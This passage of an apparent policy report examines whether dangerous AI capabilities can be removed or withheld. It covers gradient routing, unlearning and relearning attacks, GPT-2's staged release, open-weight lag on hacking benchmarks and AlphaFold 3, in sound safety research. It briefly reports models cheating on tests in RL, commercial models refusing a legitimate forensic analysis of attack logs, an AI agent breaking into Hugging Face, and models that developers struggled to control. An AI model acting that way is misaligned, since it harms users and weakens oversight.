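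O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that being rude takes no precise knowledge, so a model can do it without having read much rude text, and that some exposure may help a model recognise what to avoid. Hacking doesn't fit either category well, because it depends on precise knowledge, much of which programmers also need.

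Results from other filters are broadly consistent with this. Casper and colleagues report that filters seem to last when they cover a whole field of science and to fail when they cover a narrow topic, presumably because a model that knows the surrounding field can work out the little that was removed. Hacking would then be close to the worst case, since the surrounding field is programming, which no developer will leave out. Casper and colleagues also list a failure in biology itself, where Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The cause is hard to establish because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how.

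The contrast between biology and hacking is still weaker evidence than it looks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of small models from the start and tested the models' knowledge of facts. Moonshot filtered the data of an enormous model late in training and tested a skill. Any of these differences, not only the subject, could explain why the first filter worked and the second did not. Biology also requires skills that multiple-choice questions don't measure, such as working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model might do badly on the questions and still be a useful laboratory assistant to someone who supplies the missing facts.

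Better evidence would come from testing facts and skills in the same model. A developer could remove security material from every stage of training, then ask the model factual questions about security without reference material, and ask it to write exploits given the source code and a hint. If filtering sharply lowers the model's score on the factual questions but barely changes its score on the exploits, the explanation is probably right. If both scores fall, Moonshot filtered too late. The experiment would need models of several sizes, because a filter that works at 7 billion weights may fail at a trillion.

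The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the ability would also be informative. A model that lacks the skill should need a great deal, whereas one that lacks only the vocabulary should recover after a few examples.

Training large models just for such experiments is expensive, but Moonshot already has two versions of K3.1 Pro that differ in their security data, so it could do part of the work cheaply. Running both on several hundred exploit tasks would show whether the 9.5-point gap is real, and running them on Terminal-Bench would show how much the removal hurt ordinary coding. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could publish the same comparison.

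## Can a dangerous capability be confined to a removable part?

A developer who filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data gets a model without it. Approved virologists or security teams who need that knowledge would require a second model, which costs about as much again to train. Capability localisation, which confines the dangerous capability to a removable set of weights, could produce both versions from one training run. The developer could publish the model without those weights and keep the complete version for approved users.

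Confining a dangerous capability to a removable part has worked quite well in models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Attempts on finished models with tens of billions of weights have only partly succeeded, and nobody has shown that this approach can separate hacking ability from ordinary programming ability.

### Gradient routing

Training software adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the type of text decide which weights may move. Their method has three steps:

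1. A person or program labels the dangerous text in the training data.
2. The model processes this text with all its weights, but the resulting corrections reach only the weights the developer has chosen to make removable.
3. After training, the developer deletes those weights.

The simplest form of the update rule is:

new weight = old weight − η × m × g

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The mask, m, is 1 if the current example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, m is always 1. Cloud and colleagues apply the mask slightly earlier, to the error signals that are passed back through the network, so it also affects the layers those signals would have reached next.

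### A network with four weights

Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 for any text about biology. The second, x₂, is 1 only if the text describes a dangerous technique. The network calculates:

answer = (k₁ + r₁) × x₁ + (k₂ + r₂) × x₂

The developer will keep the weights k₁ and k₂ and delete r₁ and r₂. The right answer is 1 for ordinary biology and 3 for a dangerous text. After training on some ordinary examples, k₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0.

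The network answers 1 on its first dangerous text, which is 2 too low. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is −2 for all four weights. The mask is 0 for k₁ and k₂, so they stay the same. It is 1 for r₁ and r₂, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each becomes 0 − 0.5 × 1 × (−2) = 1. The answer is now 3, and deleting r₁ and r₂ returns it to 1. Without the mask, small corrections would have raised all four weights equally, by 0.5 each, until the answer reached 3. Deleting r₁ and r₂ would then leave an answer of 2, so the public model would keep half of what the network had learnt.

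As a side effect of the masked update, the network now outputs k₁ + r₁ = 2 for ordinary biology instead of the correct 1. If further training corrected this by lowering k₁, deleting r₁ would damage the public model. The developer can prevent that by switching off r₁ and r₂ during training on some of the ordinary texts, so that k₁ alone has to produce the right output, and leaving all the weights on for the rest. Training on all three kinds of example brings the weights to k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0, r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 2. The full network then outputs 1 and 3, and the public one outputs 1 for both.

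Real networks separate less cleanly. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and sent the corrections for 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small removable region. Deleting the region raised the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 1.7 on texts close to biological weapons and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was not specific to biology. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The lasting damage fell mainly on biology, as intended, but it was modest.

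### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the four-weight example, in every layer. They also switched off the removable weights for some of the harmless text. They call the improved method selective gradient masking.

The main test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled 3.7% of those tokens as biology. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.

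Shilov and colleagues compared the result with the results of two filters. The narrow filter removed articles on biology, and the broad one also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows, for each subject, how much of an ordinary model's training computation would give the same performance.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
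|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Narrow filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter. It made the model slightly worse at general knowledge. The filtered models scored above 100% on general knowledge because the computation saved by filtering was used to train them on other articles.

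Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the models' biology knowledge by fine-tuning them on a mixture of biology and other articles. The masked model needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model. The model trained with the broad filter also needed 350, and the one trained with the narrow filter needed 325. A model treated with a common unlearning method after training needed only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much as the whole training collection contained.

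The masked model was also slightly weaker overall before relearning began, which could have slowed it down. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models had equal general knowledge. In that comparison, the masked model relearnt some biology faster at first and then took about as long as the narrowly filtered model. Some of the knowledge was therefore probably removed less deeply than the 350 steps suggest.

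The complete version was more disappointing for anyone who wants to serve approved users. Before deletion, it had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model after 15% of its training, because the strict masks let biology texts update so few weights. Looser masks and a larger removable part raised this to 70%, but the public version then kept 12% instead of 1%. Removing more biology knowledge from the public version therefore means giving up more of it in the specialists' version.

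### Dangerous text that nobody labelled

With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from unlabeled dangerous text may still end up in the removable weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

The four-weight network shows how this could happen. Once r₂ is 2, the network already gives the right answer of 3 for an unlabelled dangerous text. With no error to correct, k₁ and k₂ don't change, and nothing leaks into the public model. If the same text had come before r₂ had learnt anything, the correction would have spread over all four weights. So the removable weights have to learn from labelled examples early enough to handle the unlabelled ones.

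Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a model with 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the missed text leaked, compared with all of it, by definition, in a filtered model. The leak was larger in smaller models.

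This is encouraging, but Spanish is about as easy to separate from English as any subject could be. The researchers also chose the missing labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous passages in a rare language or ones that use harmless vocabulary. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that absorption can reach related material that nobody labelled. They sent corrections for the single word "California" to one position in a model's internal signals, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found something similar for cheating on tests. A monitor that recognised one kind of cheating was enough to keep a model with 8 billion weights from learning the others.

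The explanation for absorption is also uncertain. Shilov and colleagues checked which weights unlabelled text would change. Spanish text mostly changed the removable weights, but it changed the kept weights nearly as strongly as English text did. The researchers suspect that the direction of those changes matters as much as their size.

### Separate modules

A developer can also add whole modules for particular subjects and leave some out. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a language model that organisations can contribute to without sharing their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several networks called experts and a router chooses which experts process each token. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights. Each organisation copies it, trains the copy further on its own data and returns the result as an expert. The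 finished model has 37 billion weights, and anyone assembling it can omit an expert.

The rest of the model has never processed the omitted expert's data, so leaving the expert out is as good as filtering that data, provided the same information isn't also in the public data. The separation reduces performance somewhat. In a comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points over eight tests. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together, with twice FlexOlmo's computation, averaged 51.5, and one with the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data averaged 46.3. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) explain in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that modules trained in isolation cannot benefit from one another's data. Their model shares most of what it learns and keeps only the facts specific to one source in removable units. It could forget any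 one of about six million Wikipedia articles. This approach suits copyright claims better than the removal of dangerous knowledge, because a fact that also appears in other articles stays in the model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combines modules with gradient routing. The model has a large core and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stands in for a company's private code. Corrections from virology papers always reach the virology module but only sometimes reach the core. Because users can be given any combination of the modules, one training run produces 16 versions. Filtering would need a separate run for each version, and training the five versions compared in the paper that way cost five times as much.

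At 800 million weights, the modular model closely matched the filtered models on both the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. This held up to 5 billion weights, and the removal became more thorough as the models grew. The trend at 2 and 5 billion weights is based on one run at each size.

A simpler design did nearly as well in this test. The researchers trained the core on ordinary data only, then trained a small add-on for each subject. A developer with good labels may need nothing more complicated, though the add-ons worked less well when users switched on several at once, and they did not protect against missing labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the add-ons and filtering both left the model with as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model has after 85% of its training. With gradient routing the figure was 60%, which is clearly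 better but still a lot of knowledge to leave in a public model.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning takes far less compute than any of these methods because it starts from a finished model. One common method, representation misdirection, fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled signals in its middle layers while other text produces the usual ones. Other methods penalise the model for predicting the dangerous text correctly. But most of the weights that held the knowledge remain, so a little fine-tuning often brings it back.

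The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with representation misdirection. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unrelated examples did not restore the forgotten knowledge, but a small number of related ones restored it fully. In those tests, retraining on biology also restored some of the forgotten cybersecurity knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on biological knowledge, and none prevented relearning once the testers tried enough learning rates.

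Researchers have recently made unlearning harder to reverse. After unlearning with a standard method, a model with 7 billion weights answered 26% of biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised its score to 63%. The same attack raised the score to only 36% when the model was unlearned with the hardened method from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports a smaller rebound with a different method. But 60 examples is a very weak attack. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood one that used 305 million tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult.

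### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Gradient routing normally has to start at the beginning of training, so it is little help to a developer who has already trained a large model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to move the dangerous knowledge after training. They used three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights.

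They first added eight experts to each layer, copied from the ones the model used much more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. They weakened the originals and continued training. In this stage, dangerous text could change only the new experts, and the model had to process ordinary text without them. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used representation misdirection to clean up what remained. The table shows how Qwen3.5 scored on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%.

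| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted and the rest cleaned up (the public version) | 32.4% |
| Public version with the new experts put back | 80.8% |
| Public version after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% |
| Full version after the same fine-tuning, with the new experts then deleted | 42.8% |
| Unlearning alone, after the same fine-tuning | 78.3% |

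Putting the experts back restored nearly everything, so an approved user would get almost the original model. But deleting them removed only about a third of the knowledge the model had shown beyond guessing. The rest of the reduction came from unlearning, and much of that reduction did not last.

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which is well below the 78.3% for unlearning alone. A developer can get this result by fine-tuning the full version and then deleting the experts before release, because the router sends related text to those experts. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so the relevant figure for that person is 63.0%. The fine-tuning was also not an attack, since it used general instructions from which the researchers had removed the life sciences, whereas someone trying to restore the knowledge would use biology texts.

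The results for cybersecurity questions were better. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, and the same ordinary fine-tuning of the public version raised it only to 35.9%. General ability fell little in most tests, although another model, Gemma 4, dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% on mathematical word problems before recovering during later training.

### What remains untested at full size

The largest model that researchers have trained with removable modules from the start has 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 560 times as many. The trend in the small models is favourable, but leading models also go through long reinforcement learning after initial training, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether later training strengthens or weakens the separation. Moonshot found that its model's hacking ability rose during reinforcement learning of this kind.

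The attacks in these tests were also small. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each removed subject with about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it. All the studies measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions, and none checked whether the public version could help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to share a weakness of filtering, which is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt.

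A removable part that the developer keeps is also a target for theft. A module in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. Anyone who obtained it could attach it to the public model to get the full version, and the developer could not recall the module or the public model. A developer who filters the data and never trains the second version has no such file to protect.

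### When the useful skill is the dangerous skill

Even in the biology tests, neighbouring subjects suffered. In Shilov and colleagues' test, deleting biology set the model back in medicine, chemistry and environmental science by the equivalent of more than a third of its training. Jin and colleagues found that most of Qwen3.5's losses on a general test came from ten biology and health subjects. A hospital might accept such losses in a model that schedules appointments, but not in one that helps doctors.

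Hacking is harder to isolate because writing exploits is mostly programming. If the developer confines only security texts to the removable part, the public model still learns most of the skill from ordinary code, but if ordinary code is confined there too, the public model can't program. Moonshot's partly filtered model remained good at hacking, which suggests that confining only security texts would leave hacking skill in the public model. The cybersecurity questions in Jin and colleagues' test can't settle this, because a model that can no longer name an attack may still be able to carry it out.

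Cloud and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a filter might have to remove nearly all biology from the training data to stop a model from working out the dangerous part, whereas gradient routing could in principle isolate a smaller set of abilities. They accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues say that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities cleanly when they overlap substantially.

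For a skill like this, the difference between attack and defence is mostly whose system the user is working on, and a model's weights don't contain that information. Anthropic can ask security teams whose systems they work on before giving them Mythos, but deleting the skill from a published model takes it from attackers and defenders alike.

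## How long does withholding delay others, and what does it cost?

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model can still withhold the whole model for a time. The delay lasts until someone else builds, steals or publishes something about as good. That took about six months for GPT-2 in 2019, and it seems to take four to seven months for the hacking ability of leading models in 2026. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on who has to wait.

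### GPT-2's four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries to write something good. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. OpenAI therefore published the smallest of four versions and withheld the rest, along with the training code and data.

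OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong decision. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. In May it turned the experiment into a staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
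| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Half | A report on social effects and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | A stronger detector |

Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could watch what people did with a weaker model before it published a stronger one.

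### What OpenAI learnt in nine months

Four research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could download them. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked the three or four most readable of 20 attempts. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, readers found the 355-million-weight version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was about 75%, close to the rate for real articles.

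Picking the best attempts makes a model look better than it is, and somebody producing fake news in bulk wouldn't have time to pick. Kreps and McCain therefore repeated the study with a program that only screened out obvious faults. OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Some readers noticed mistakes but still trusted a story because it seemed plausible.

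The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, with the usual weakness that each release raises the baseline for the next. The two steps after May added 0.84 points in total.

Of the other partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and the resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon tested the model for bias.

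OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no working code. The discussion, which OpenAI attributed mostly to press coverage, had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

This is decent evidence that amateurs weren't misusing the model. It provides very little information about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also can't show that the delay prevented any harm, since hardly anybody seemed to be doing harm with the versions already published.

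### Who could copy GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though VentureBeat reported five. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published a full-size imitation in August, partly to show that it could be done. By then, Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights.

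Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 could download one about six months after the announcement. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model. It said that larger models had appeared since August but that it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 the day after OpenAI announced it. GPT-2's predecessor took a month to train on eight chips, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so a copy would need 80 chips for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. Howard thought another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to produce a copy.

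On those figures, withholding GPT-2 would stop small organisations from using it but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign. Howard thought the best defence against such a campaign was for many people to have the same tools. But publishing the model without warning would leave nobody time to prepare, and Howard couldn't decide whether that was worse than withholding it.

The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release accomplished little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful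 precedent.

The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI couldn't have known in February how little misuse it would find, and delaying a text generator for nine months to find out did little harm.

### The gap in 2026

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its largest version. Few developers that release weights now wait that long. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, and the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day of the announcement. The long delays now apply to the strongest closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, so others have to wait until an open-weight model catches up.

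Shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured how far behind it was at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). On average, the US models managed to run code of their choice on the target for 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

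The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

These results contradict *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a June article claiming that open-weight models had closed the gap. But the comparison overstates how much more a US model would help an ordinary criminal. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which the public can't do, whereas K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

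A difference in scores doesn't show how many months separate two models, so AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar estimate from Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

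A further check comes from ExploitBench, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had earlier scored 57.2%, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. This comparison is the weakest in the table because the two scores may come from different set-ups.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model that it matched or passed | Delay |
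|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Just under 7 months |

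Keeping a leading model's weights private probably delays people who depend on downloadable models by four to seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same narrowing on a set of multi-stage attacks. No model could complete any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and K3 did so in the summer. K3 still failed at Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

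A delay of four to seven months is shorter than some of the research that a staged release is supposed to allow, which Solaiman says can take from several weeks to years. Attacks can also cost less once the delay ends. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The gap may widen again. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Closed models have also kept improving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a harder simulated network with protections such as endpoint security, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models'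 safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. If the lag stays the same, people will be able to download a model of that strength by about the middle of 2027.

### A model of who waits

Commey considers whom those months delay, distinguishing skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists with few resources and from defenders. Defenders and skilled attackers who can't get the withheld model look for an adequate substitute, which they might steal, buy through a middleman, build themselves or download from a competing developer.

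Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If λ is the group's rate per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once, so it helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting:

capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. One of Commey's cases concerns what release would have added after one year if skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5. The last column applies Commey's remark that opportunists have almost no alternative.

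| | Skilled attackers | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 6 months | 2 years | No substitute |
| Chance of still waiting after a year | 14% | 61% | 100% |
| Added by release if the model is equally useful to all | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Added if it is five times as useful to skilled attackers | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In the third row, which illustrates the main result, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, so withholding gives the attackers a head start and release adds more to the defenders. This result is easily reversed. In the fourth row, release still adds more to the attackers because the model is much better at attack than at defence. Opportunists gain the most from release in both rows, but this doesn't establish how much harm they would do with the model.

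Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish. The full calculation also counts other benefits of access, the effect of safeguards, and the harm of being unable to recall a model. Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of invented inputs and compared four policies:

- Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of combinations.
- Giving selected defenders a head start and then publishing was best in 31.3%.
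- Keeping the model under controlled access was best in 18.3%.
- Publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%.

Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrow ranges for the inputs and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide, so these shares aren't probabilities. The calculation is useful mainly as a list of what a developer would have to measure before claiming that a delay helps.

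### Can attackers get it anyway?

The argument against withholding depends on skilled attackers being able to get a substitute faster than defenders can. Commey treats this as a possibility and lists both groups' waiting times among six quantities that nobody has measured.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary criminals often don't get a substitute for a withheld model before defenders do. Their easiest substitute is a downloadable model, which defenders can get on the same day. Commey's calculation draws the two groups' waiting times independently, so it can't represent one release that ends both waits. Defenders also have a legal route that attackers lack, through the vetted programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run. If the average wait for a downloadable substitute is four to seven months, the arrival rate is between 1.7 and 3 a year for everyone who can run the model. Commey's illustrative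 starting rates are much lower, at 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders.

The assumption is more plausible for governments. A state agency can steal weights or pay for its own training. It can also afford the chips that K3 needs, which a small hospital can't.

Defenders benefit from early access only if they get their patches installed in time. Commey gives the chance that they do so before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

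chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of succeeding. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that chance, because attackers would usually find a substitute before defenders had protection in place. If defenders need about five months, attackers need six, and the head start lasts six months, the chance of success is about 50%.

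Some defenders have used their head start. A post that Mediafax reproduces summarises a study of 13 US firms that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. These firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more than a group of 26 large firms from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and disclosed flaws aren't always patched, so even the 40% figure may overstate the protection.

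### AlphaFold 3

Withholding a model may delay only people who aren't attackers. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in Nature. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 it published only pseudocode, an outline of the steps that a computer can't run, and opened a free web server. It limited daily predictions on the server, banned commercial use and didn't let users enter new drug molecules.

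Scientists protested within days. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter to Nature. They objected that without the code they could not check or build on the results, and that the journal had not enforced its own code-sharing rules. Nature's editors replied that they allow exceptions and take biosecurity into account. DeepMind promised a release for academics within six months. On 11 November it published the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights.

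By then others had rebuilt much of the system. The Chinese company Baidu published HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, which companies may also use, within days of DeepMind's release. The delay had again lasted about half a year.

DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but Pushmeet Kohli, its head of science, told Nature that the company also wanted to give scientists access without compromising Isomorphic's drug discovery. That commercial interest explains the ban on new drug molecules better than biosecurity does.

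A company earns money from controlled access whether or not the limits make anyone safer, as Commey points out, so it may withhold more than is good for society. It may also publish too much, when free weights win it users and misuse harms other people. Commey suggests that developers write down whom a restriction delays, for how long, on what evidence, and what would make them reconsider. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-2 by naming the misuses it feared and setting a date to review the decision. DeepMind gave a date for AlphaFold 3, but its critics had little information about what danger the delay was meant to prevent.

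### Scrutiny and dependence

Outsiders can study a withheld model only on its developer's terms. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required a progress report every four weeks and a copy of each manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could stop publication only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as safety. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

Those terms may have been reasonable for four trusted partners, but they give testers a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets it. Such a board would also help choose testers the developer wouldn't have thought of. It would do less to prevent leaks such as Stable Diffusion's, which become more likely as more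 people hold the weights.

Withholding also makes defenders depend on a few companies' decisions. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Commey, the company's security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models but having a vetted model ready to run locally.

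ORF Middle East makes a related criticism, that people drawing up lists of a few hundred approved organisations can't know who will be attacked next. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wider vetting programmes reduce this problem, but an organisation under attack may not be able to wait even two days for approval. In this case an open-weight model about four months behind the leading ones was good enough, but the months of delay hurt a defender who needs the strongest model during an attack.

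### Models that stay inside the company

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to go further and reserve future models for internal use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how common these views are.

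Models of this kind already exist. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many experimental versions it trains in ordinary research, so the decision was not necessarily about safety.

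The case for internal use is that a company can share what a model produces without letting anyone else direct it. Mills describes proposals to offer such models' abilities through products for business, science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has already presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using an unreleased version of Claude, and readers can check the proof without access to the model. But the company would decide which problems its best model works on, and its competitors and critics would have to use weaker ones.

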